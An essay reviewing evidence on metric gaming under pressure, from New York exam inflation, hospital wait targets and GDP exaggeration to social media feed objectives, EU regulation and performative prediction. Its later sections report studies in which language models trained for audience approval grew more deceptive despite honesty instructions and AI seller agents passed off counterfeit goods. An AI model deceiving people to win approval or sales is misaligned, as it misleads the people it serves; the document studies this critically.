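A cut-off often produces bunching, an excess of cases just past the cut-off and usually a shortage just before it. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) uses bunching to study New York's Regents exams, which students must pass to graduate from high school. Until the early 2010s, teachers graded these exams at the students' own schools. The main pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100, depending on the diploma and the year a student started high school.

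Suppose 100 students deserve each score from 60 to 65, and teachers raise 40 of the students at each score below 65 to exactly 65. A graph would then show 60 students at each score from 60 to 64 and 300 at 65, so the 200 extra students at the pass mark match the 200 missing below it. Real scores are less even, so Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to estimate how many students would have received each score near the pass marks without inflation. They concluded that between 2004 and 2010, teachers had inflated about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all core-subject exams.

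The jump in behaviour at 65 does not require tipping, because it can occur without teachers copying one another. One more point turns a fail into a pass for a student with 64, but makes little difference to a student with 66. Without the pass mark, there would be no spike. Suppose a teacher raises a score whenever the value of passing to the student exceeds the teacher's reluctance to cheat, and that reluctance is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across teachers. If the value of passing is 4, teachers raise 40% of the near misses. If it rises to 5, they raise 50%, and the spike in the example grows from 300 students to 350. The spike stays at 65, while its height changes smoothly with the stakes.

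The New York results also depend heavily on whose stakes one measures. Dee and colleagues compared manipulation where schools and teachers had more to gain from higher scores with manipulation where they had less to gain.

| Comparison | Near misses inflated, lower stakes | Near misses inflated, higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after federal and city accountability systems | 60.0% | 42.4% |
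| Schools that met or missed federal progress goals | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| Schools the city graded A or B, and D or F | 42.1% | 43.4% |
| Schools without and with a bonus of up to $3,000 per staff member | 44.2% | 41.3% |

Higher stakes for schools and teachers either made little difference to manipulation or were associated with less of it. The bonus comparison is the most convincing of the four comparisons because it comes from a randomized experiment. Dee and colleagues think that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. The stakes for students do seem to have mattered. As New York phased out the diploma that required a score of only 55, manipulation at 55 shrank over several years and manipulation at 65 grew. This looks like a gradual response to a changing incentive, which a plot of manipulation against the bonuses would not show.

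The opportunity to manipulate scores mattered at least as much as the stakes. New York City's tests for younger pupils also had high stakes and cut-offs, but the state graded them centrally, and their scores show no bunching. In May 2011, the state told high schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just below the pass mark. At schools that later joined a trial of central grading, the share of near misses manipulated at the 65 cut-off fell from 73% in June 2010 to 17% in June 2011, and to practically zero in June 2012, when teachers from other schools graded the exams. At schools outside the trial, the share fell from 62% to 13% and stayed near 12% in 2012, and manipulation disappeared once central grading reached them in 2013.

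A practice at least ten years old ended within about two years, with no sign of the lock-in we would expect from a tipping point. However, the state had removed the opportunity to manipulate scores rather than lowered the stakes, so this is not a clean test for hysteresis. Bunching also reveals only manipulation that changes abruptly at the cut-off. If teachers had given everyone two extra points, the score distribution would have stayed smooth, and Dee and colleagues could not have told generous grading from real ability.

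Inflating a score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10. Many students who failed after the reforms studied further and retook the exam, and some then scored well above the pass mark. Earlier students whose scores were inflated had passed without that extra study, so they missed the learning that came with it.

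Teachers inflated 60% of near misses in 2001 and 2002, but The Wall Street Journal didn't expose the bunching until February 2011. A state education official acknowledged that people had known about the anomalies for some time. The date of a scandal therefore may not show when a gap opened or how fast it grew.

### The four-hour wait

English hospitals faced unusually strong pressure to meet targets from 2001 to 2005, when the government published annual ratings that gave each hospital organization between zero and three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe a system of targets with "an element of terror" and compare it to the Soviet regime, which was successful at first and then collapsed. They argue that such a system assumes both that a measured part can stand for the whole service and that gaming and measurement errors don't matter. They test these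 assumptions against reported successes and gaming in English health care. The Soviet analogy suggests that a similar system could collapse, but it cannot show how much pressure would make a hospital's performance start to decline.

One of the targets limited waits in emergency departments. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a share the government later lowered to 95%. Managers risked losing their jobs if their hospitals missed the target. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) used the bunching of waits around four hours to estimate what doctors would have done without the policy. The policy shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients, and admitting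 a patient was one way to meet the target.

Deaths fell by 14%, so patients benefited even though the target distorted medical decisions. Bunching therefore shows only that people responded to a cut-off. An independent measure, in this case mortality, is needed to tell whether the response did harm.

The reason deaths fell is less certain. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers report that mortality fell more in groups of patients whose waits fell more, but not in groups with larger increases in admissions. They think shorter waits saved the lives, but they acknowledge that this comparison is not causal. Later figures are consistent with their explanation. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes 5.2 million patients admitted from English emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018. They waited almost five hours on average, about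 38% waited longer than four, and deaths rose with waits beyond five hours. But patients who waited longer may have differed in other ways that affected their survival.

NEJM Clinician summarizes interviews at nine hospitals where, before the target, 76 to 95% of patients left the department within four hours, depending on the hospital. Afterwards, the range was 86 to 99%. A hospital that started at 76% had to change far more than one at 95%, so a larger study could compare what happened to patients at each starting level. The 14% estimate combines all levels and does not show what a three-hour or two-hour limit would have done. Deaths might have fallen further, or doctors might have begun to miss serious conditions.

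### Growth figures and independent checks

Chinese local governments supply the data for the national accounts, and the central government rewards them for meeting growth and investment targets. The National Bureau of Statistics knows that they exaggerate, so it adjusts their figures downwards. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the adjustments have averaged about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. On the production side, the difference between local and national GDP comes entirely from industrial output.

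To check whether the adjustments were large enough, Chen and colleagues used local indicators that officials were less likely to manipulate. They estimated that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official national figure, and that the investment rate in 2016 was 7 points lower. NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate* explains that the adjustments were roughly accurate until 2008 and increasingly too small after that. Since the adjustments stayed at about 5 to 6% of GDP, local exaggeration was probably fairly steady until 2008 and then grew year by year, which would be a change in slope rather than a sudden jump.

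Rising stakes may not have caused the bend. Local officials had a reason to exaggerate both before and after 2008, and plotting the error against the stakes would require an estimate of how much a point of reported growth was worth to them each year. The shape also depends on which figure one plots. A constant error of 1.7 percentage points a year in the growth rate is a flat line, but by 2016 it would have accumulated into an overstatement of about 13% in the size of the economy. The estimates could also be wrong if changes in the economy altered the relationship between output and the indicators used to estimate it.

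*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP growth in many countries with the light that satellites record at night. This light increases as an economy grows and is hard for governments to fake. Martinez found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP under more authoritarian governments. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%.

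*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), an earlier draft of Martinez's paper, reports that economic structure, urbanization, electrification and the capacity of statistical offices do not explain why autocracies report more growth than their lights suggest. Martinez also finds that the difference is larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth, before elections, or after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, he adds that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption and does not appear in trade, where other countries' records would expose it. A different relationship between light and output in autocracies, such as from building many unlit factories, would not readily explain this pattern.

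These comparisons show that exaggeration increases with the incentive, but they don't establish the shape of that increase. They pool many countries, so sudden changes in individual countries could average out. The type of government is also an imperfect measure of pressure. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* points out that all governments have an incentive to overstate growth, but strong democracies have more checks against it. The difference between regimes may therefore be mostly one of opportunity, as it was between locally and centrally graded exams in New York.

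The studies of Texas, Chicago and the English hospitals compared too few levels of pressure to tell whether the gap grew smoothly or jumped. The Chinese data cover many years but lack a yearly measure of the stakes. The best evidence of a gradual response comes from New York, and none of the studies demonstrates a tipping point.

| Metric | Stakes | Gap or effect | Shape | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
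| Kentucky state test | Money for teachers in improving schools | Teachers credited early gains mainly to preparation and familiarity | Unknown | Weak: teachers' opinions |
| Texas state test | Graduation, evaluations, some pay | More than half of the reading gain missing on NAEP | Unknown: two dates | Moderate: independent test with different content |
| Chicago classroom tests | Higher after 1996, mostly for low achievers | Serious cheating in at least 4–5% of classrooms | Sharp rise where stakes rose, but too few levels to identify a threshold | Strong on cheating, weaker on shape |
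| New York exit exams | Diplomas for students, ratings and bonuses for schools | About 44% of near misses inflated | Jump at the pass mark, gradual change as diploma rules changed | Strong near the pass mark, silent elsewhere |
| English four-hour wait | Managers' jobs, hospital finances | More admissions, but 14% fewer deaths | Unknown: effectively one target | Strong on the overall effect, weaker on its cause |
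| Chinese GDP | Rewards for local officials | Growth overstated by 1.7 points a year, 2008–2016 | Apparent bend after 2008 | Moderate: depends on substitute indicators |
| GDP in autocracies | Elections, aid, low growth | Growth overstated by about 35% | Larger with stronger incentives, exact curve unknown | Moderate: many countries, indirect check |

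## What happened when platforms changed what their feeds optimize

A platform can change its feed's objective for every user overnight, whereas a school reform can take years to reach every classroom. A large response to a large change is consistent with either a smooth curve or a break. Better evidence comes from how long the response takes, whether a smaller change has a proportionately smaller effect, and whether the effect disappears when the platform changes back.

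### How a feed scores posts

A platform ranks posts by estimating how likely the user is to like each one, reply to it, keep watching it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten such predictions, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). In the code Twitter published that spring, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

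Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a political insult, the chances are 4% and 3%. If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 2, the photo scores 0.12 and the insult 0.10. If the company raises the value of a reply to 5, the photo scores 0.15 and the insult 0.19. The insult overtakes the photo once a reply is worth more than 3 points. Other pairs of posts switch order at other values, so the share of insults across millions of feeds could still rise gradually as the company raises the value of a reply.

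### Changes of objective since 2012

Until March 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that attracted clicks, even if viewers soon stopped watching. The company then began to suggest videos that kept people watching, and it also counted the videos they watched next. It explained the change to creators in a September post (YouTube, 2012) and later adjusted its search results in the same way. Total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising. YouTube took this as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found, so it was using its metric, viewing time, as evidence about its goal, viewer satisfaction.

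Creators had already started to adapt. Some shortened their videos, hoping that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire. Because the two tactics have opposite effects on length, the average video length could have stayed the same while many creators changed what they made.

According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, YouTube said watch time kept growing by 50% a year after the switch, though some of that growth must have come from new users and better phones. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company blamed the focus on watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos, and that YouTube was working on a new metric called "quality watch time". YouTube had adopted watch time to get rid of clickbait, so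 it had replaced one proxy that creators exploited with another. The complaints do not show how fast the gap opened, because they did not include a yearly measure of what viewers thought of the time they spent.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that got people talking to each other, which it called "meaningful social interactions", over posts they only read or watched. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A Facebook report from 2019 cited a Polish political party whose staff estimated that the change had led them to raise their share of negative posts from half to 80%. The party was judging its own behaviour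 and had a reason to blame Facebook, so the figure is only a rough guide. If it is roughly right, the increase took little more than a year.

Facebook later cut the weight of the angry emoji in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. The Washington Post reported, from the same set of documents, that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity on the site stayed about the same. This can happen when a company has already pushed a metric close to its maximum. The metric's curve is nearly flat there, so backing off a little barely lowers it, while the goal, which has its maximum somewhere else, can improve noticeably.

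A longer record suggests that the amount of political content is hard to change. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) follows three changes to the News Feed for one to four years each. All three shifted the ranking towards personal and conversational posts, and one, in 2021, explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news. The researchers fitted a statistical model to data from before each change and used it to estimate what the volume of political posts would have been without it. The actual volume differed from that estimate by less than 1% over every period, and the difference was not statistically significant until the third year. The later difference could be the start of a slow drift, or it could arise because a forecast from old data gets less reliable each year. Political posts could also have become a smaller share of all posts despite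 their steady volume, if other kinds of post increased.

Until 2016, Twitter, now X, showed people the latest posts from accounts they followed. That year it introduced a feed ranked by an algorithm, but kept a randomly chosen group, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group for comparison and found that the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

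In January 2026, X published the code for a newer feed that uses a model based on Grok, xAI's language model, to predict what users will do. The feed still scores posts by adding up weighted predictions. But better predictions make it easier to find the posts with the highest scores, so X could be applying more optimization pressure even if it didn't change any of the weights.

### Experiments that switch individual users

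During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a chronological feed for three months. The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. As they report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, people on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their level of polarization did not detectably change. Two related experiments, which reduced reshared posts and posts from politically like-minded sources, did not change attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

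Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta, which owns both platforms, had changed the default ranking during the experiment. Around the election it introduced emergency measures against misinformation, and by their estimate these cut the share of misinformation in people's feeds by about a quarter. The default feed in the study was therefore not the one people used in an ordinary month, and the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content may not hold at other times. The change doesn't invalidate the comparison between the two groups, because Guess and colleagues assigned people to them at random, but it does mean that the default feed can't be plotted as a single point against optimization pressure.

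Milli and colleagues looked for a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they made users feel worse about that side (0.17). In earlier experiments at Twitter, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform, but users in this study did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

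The researchers also built a third timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced what users already believed, so stated preference is also an imperfect proxy. This timeline ranks tweets by a different standard and is not a midpoint between the other two, so comparing the three cannot show whether the gap grows smoothly or breaks at a threshold.

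An experiment on X in 2024 comes closer to doing so, because it varied one kind of content in both directions. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes either down or up in people's feeds. About 1,250 people took part for ten days. Moving the posts down reduced anger by 5.05 points and sadness by 3.68. Moving them up increased anger by 5.13 points and sadness by 4.38. People's feelings about the other party also shifted by roughly two points out of 100.

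A linear relationship would produce this symmetry, although the two changes in exposure may not have been equally large. The emotional effects were no longer significant after the experiment, so there was no sign that they lasted. Neither change measurably affected how often people opened X. As with the angry emoji, it seems the platform could have reduced the harm without losing much engagement, at least for ten days.

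Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching the algorithm on had effects that switching it off did not reverse. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so they could compare the effects of switching in each direction.

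| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes, more conservative | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

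The figures above are in standard deviations. The algorithm showed people 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 58% fewer posts from news organizations. People who were switched to it were more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% versus 8.0%). Gauthier and colleagues think this explains the asymmetry, because the accounts people discover through the algorithm stay in their feed after they turn it off. People who had been switched to the algorithm had 60% more conservative posts in their chronological feeds than people who had not.

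This looks like hysteresis, but the experiment did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. It compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had mostly kept the default, and the two groups may differ in personality or in how much they want to control what they see. The effects held up after adjustment for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but the researchers acknowledge that unrecorded ones could matter.

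Lasting effects do not require a tipping point, either. Suppose someone follows ten political activists, and the algorithm leads them to follow one more each week. If they turn the algorithm off after seven weeks, they will still follow 17, even though the number grew at a constant rate. The feed would reach a tipping point only if the new accounts led the user to further accounts without the algorithm's help, for example by reposting one another, and did so faster than the user unfollowed accounts.

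The X study measures how people respond to the feed, and a move towards conservative views counts as a gap between metric and goal only on some views of what the feed is for. The study still shows that a null result from switching an algorithm off, such as the one on Facebook and Instagram, does not prove that the algorithm never had an effect. The null result for partisanship is also open to doubt, because the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identity may take much longer to shift than the several weeks of an experiment. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also found that changing the feed affected attitudes less than behaviour. It reports that X's algorithm showed people less news than the chronological timeline, though possibly more moderate news.

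### Switching one person and switching everyone

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so creators had no reason to change what they posted. Suppose 30% of all posts are hostile because the current algorithm gives hostile posts more reach, which raises them to 45% of what people see. Someone who switches to a chronological feed sees 30%, so an experiment would measure a difference of 15 points. If the platform switched everyone, hostile posts would lose their extra reach, and within a year or two creators might cut them to 10% of posts. The full effect would then be 35 points, more than twice what the experiment measured, and most of it would occur after the experiment had ended.

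People also influence one another. In the school model, this coupling multiplied the direct response f by 1/(1 − Jf), but an experiment on scattered individuals measures roughly f alone. If each shift in opinion led to 0.6 of a similar shift among other people, the 0.12 standard deviations that Gauthier and colleagues found would become 0.30 when everyone switched. If each shift led to more than one other, opinion could jump, though the experiment would still have measured 0.12.

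Switching everyone could also have a smaller effect than switching individuals, or one that varies in direction. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if X gave all its users a chronological feed. On average, each user would retweet 1.5 fewer posts, but in about a third of the months studied, retweeting would go up. Attention would spread more evenly over the accounts people already follow. But users in the model can see only accounts they have retweeted before, so it leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which mattered so much in the X experiment. It also leaves out any response by creators.

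The experiments therefore support a weak and fairly smooth direct response, at least over ten days to three months. The reranking experiment is the best evidence for this because it covers both directions. The experiments leave out slow adaptation, and the evidence for it is less rigorous. It comes from the YouTube creators who changed the length of their videos and the Polish party that became more negative. The Facebook record is some evidence against slow adaptation, because parties and publishers had up to four years to respond to the new rankings and the volume of political posts hardly changed, although their tone might have. None of this shows a tipping point. To test for one, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country, wait for creators to adapt, and then change it back.

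### The European cases on addictive design

European regulators may force a similar change. The Digital Services Act, an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the act. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll and autoplay, which it said put users into "autopilot mode", and asked for real screen-time breaks and a different recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission also opened proceedings that month against the online shop Shein, partly over points and similar rewards for activity.

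On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) asks the company to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". It says that users can easily dismiss Meta's existing time limits and that the limits do not meaningfully reduce use.

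The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November concerns TikTok's ranking itself. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists possible remedies, including no longer using viewing time as a signal and relying more on what users say they want. These changes would reverse, on TikTok, much of what YouTube did in 2012. The Commission also objects to how the "not interested" button works. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the algorithm gives more weight to the time a user spends watching than to the user's stated wish to see less. This is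 close to what Milli and colleagues measured. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

Like cheating at the military academies, this feedback would level off if each video led the user to watch fewer than one more on average, although the Commission's term for it, "rabbit hole", suggests that it keeps growing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated user drifted towards whatever the recommender showed, but the evidence from real users is mixed. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not through recommendations. Those studies concerned political videos on a platform where people search and subscribe, so they provide little evidence about a teenager with an eating disorder on TikTok.

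All these findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply, and the Commission could fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in a final decision. As of 6 November, the Commission had imposed no fine in the TikTok proceedings, according to *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății mintale a utilizatorilor*.

The Commission has also proposed a consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would let people turn off features such as autoplay. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes members of the European Parliament who want these features off by default. The law was still a proposal in early December, when Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared.

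The choice of default also affects how much researchers could learn from the law. If the features are on by default and few people switch them off, creators will keep making videos for everyone else, as they did during the experiments. If the features are off by default, most of the audience could lose them at once, and researchers could see whether creators change their videos in response.

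## Whether laboratory curves can be extrapolated to economies

Nobody has measured how a public goal responds to the full range of pressure on its metric. Anyone who wants to forecast that response for an economy has to borrow from laboratory studies, and how much they can borrow depends on which of four claims they want to make:

- There is a turning point, beyond which more pressure lowers the target.
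- A better proxy delays the turning point.
- The target follows the same formula as in the laboratory, with constants of its own.
- The constants are the same too, so a laboratory can locate an economy's turning point.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and the evidence for it is weaker.

### Evidence for a turning point

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in 2022 that institutions can fail in the same way as overfitted models. Developers train a model on a limited set of examples, which serve as a proxy for the new cases it will face. The model improves on both at first, but eventually it learns the quirks of the training examples and gets worse on new cases. In his view, schools that teach to a test likewise run out of ways to raise scores that also help students learn. He suggests borrowing the remedies for overfitting as well. For example, randomness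 makes overfitting harder, so a teacher could give quizzes at unannounced times.

The analogy with overfitting makes a turning point plausible, but it has limits. In machine learning, training examples and new cases often come from the same source, so collecting more examples narrows the gap, whereas an exam that leaves out essay writing stays flawed however many pupils take it. Overfitting also doesn't always get worse as models get larger. Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to ten data points. The one with 4 parameters passed smoothly near the points, the one with 10 hit every point but went to extremes elsewhere, and the one with 10,000 hit every point and stayed smooth. If institutions behaved like this, the most capable ones would not be the most dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein's essay does not supply the mathematical links between overfitting and institutions, but he calls for researchers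 to work them out.

The theorems about selection are more rigorous, and they apply to schools and companies as well as to a language model's answers. But they imply a decline only for some kinds of error, and someone still has to find out which kind a given metric has.

Experiments with simulated audiences come closer to a market. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A third model simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained these two models on the winning versions, and one of their two training methods also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. The trained models mostly became more deceptive, despite instructions to stay truthful.

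Two of the three comparisons in the abstract combine different training runs, so the figures need some care. The gains below are how far the trained model's share of the audience's choices exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm in the run with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 | Deceptive marketing +14.0% | +5.7% |
| Elections | 4.9 | Disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% | +26.2%, +8.5% |
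| Social media | 7.5 | Disinformation +188.6%, harmful encouragement +16.3% | The same |

The harms are reported as relative increases, often from a low level. Deceptive marketing rose 14%, from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about three more per thousand. That is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. The rise in disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, is more convincing, but in the other model's posts disinformation fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. With a second simulated audience, populism and deceptive marketing still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

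El and Zou compared models only before and after training, and two levels of pressure are too few to reveal a turning point. Their results support the more general worry that competing for approval can increase deception. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a recurring finding that AI agents in markets behave worse once honesty and payoff diverge. It is therefore sensible to look for a turning point in any metric under strong pressure. But a turning point is not inevitable at the pressures people actually apply, since English hospitals faced severe pressure over waiting times and deaths still fell.

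### Why a better proxy may help less outside the laboratory

Gao and colleagues found that with larger proxies, the target score peaked later and higher. Within each run, however, the proxy and the target stayed fixed, every run began from a known model, and only one model did the optimizing. In an economy, officials revise metrics, people change their behaviour, and rivals copy whatever works. Outsiders can also intervene, as when OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of the company's models on the election task.

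A better proxy can also attract more pressure. For example, an exam might have its turning point at pressure 4 in a country where schools face a pressure of 3. A new exam moves the turning point to 6, but universities trust it more and give it more weight in admissions, which raises the pressure to 7. Schools are now past the turning point, even though the new exam is better than the old one at every level of pressure.

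The economist Robert Lucas made a more general objection in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. He argued that relationships in past data depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently when policy changes. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation matches what people expect, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. For years people expect 2% inflation, so when it reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 5%. An economist who extrapolates from this pattern predicts that 6% inflation will lower unemployment to 4%. The central bank raises inflation to 6%, people come to expect that rate, and unemployment returns to 6%.

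The economist's line fitted the past and would have kept forecasting well if the policy had stayed the same. The effect of a bonus on teaching may likewise change once teachers expect the bonus to last. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by modelling people's preferences and technology, which policy is less likely to change, and working out behaviour from those. The laws Gao and colleagues found have no such foundation for schools or companies, and they contain no term for people's expectations.

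### When retraining settles and when it doesn't

The usual response to changing behaviour is to collect new data and retrain the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this eventually settles. Their condition is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, so it measures how strongly people react. β limits how fast the slope of the model's error changes when the model or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of that error around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

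For example, a bank that predicts more defaults on its loans charges higher interest, which causes more defaults. Say that 4% of borrowers would default anyway, and each percentage point of predicted defaults adds ε points to actual defaults. Each year the bank sets its prediction to the previous year's default rate. (This adapts a simple case from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), in which the data sit at 1 + εθ for a model setting θ.) If the bank minimizes squared error, β and γ are equal, so retraining settles when ε is below 1.

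| Year | Predicted defaults, ε = 0.5 | Predicted defaults, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 19% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 7.75% | 52.8% |
| 6 | 7.88% | 83.1% |

With the weaker reaction, predictions approach 8%. With the stronger one, they would pass 100% in year 7, so the bank would have to stop lending or change its method well before then. The bank's procedure and first prediction are the same in both cases.

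Even the stable outcome may not be good. At 8% the bank's predictions are exactly right, but twice as many borrowers default as would have without the higher interest. Retraining has closed the gap between the prediction and the outcome, but that doesn't mean the outcome is what people want.

Sometimes there is no stable point. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts congestion and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts clear traffic, each forecast makes itself wrong. An app that retrains on the latest traffic will alternate between the two forecasts indefinitely. *Performative Prediction* gives a mathematical example of this, where the outcome flips when the prediction crosses one half.

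Perdomo and colleagues also simulated borrowers who adjusted their credit records to please a lender, starting from real data on about 18,000 people. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. But γ/β is a worst-case limit. Retraining can fail above it, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes, but it doesn't have to. When the lender's model was adjusted one small step at a time, retraining still settled for weak reactions, although none of the tested values met that method's stricter condition for guaranteed stability. A regulator who measured ε could therefore be confident of stability below the limit, but could not use the limit to predict exactly where instability would begin.

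The theory also assumes that people respond to the same model in the same way each time. Borrowers who learn new tricks from one another would violate this assumption. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its conditions fails.

Retraining helped Wolf and colleagues in the laboratory, where the gold model did not react to the model being trained. It might be just as useful to a company whose metric few outsiders know about. For a public exam or a credit score, a better proxy delays the turning point only if people don't react too strongly and the stakes don't rise too much.

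### What simulated markets add

Several studies from 2026 put many AI agents into one market, where each has to respond to the others. The results change a lot with the model and the rules, which suggests that laboratory constants would be a poor guide to economies.

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days to customers who bought from the cheapest firm they saw. When customers compared three firms at a time, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 and none run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The firms that failed had undercut one another until they were selling below cost. In the Gemini markets, the surviving firm then raised prices to more than three times its cost.

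Giving customers more information made this worse. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five had instructions to keep prices above cost. With Claude Sonnet, the market was stable when customers compared three firms but failed when they compared five. This could be a threshold or a steep curve, since the researchers did not test four comparisons and ran each setting only three times. A curve for one firm on its own would not have predicted the failure, because each firm's survival depended on what the others charged.

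A market's rules can matter as much as the models trading in it. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. A seller earned $4 from an honestly sold high-quality product and $6 from passing off a poor one as good. When only customer ratings kept sellers in check, they made an average of 46 counterfeit sales per run. The researchers then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. Counterfeit sales fell to 14, while total sales rose from 357 to 462.

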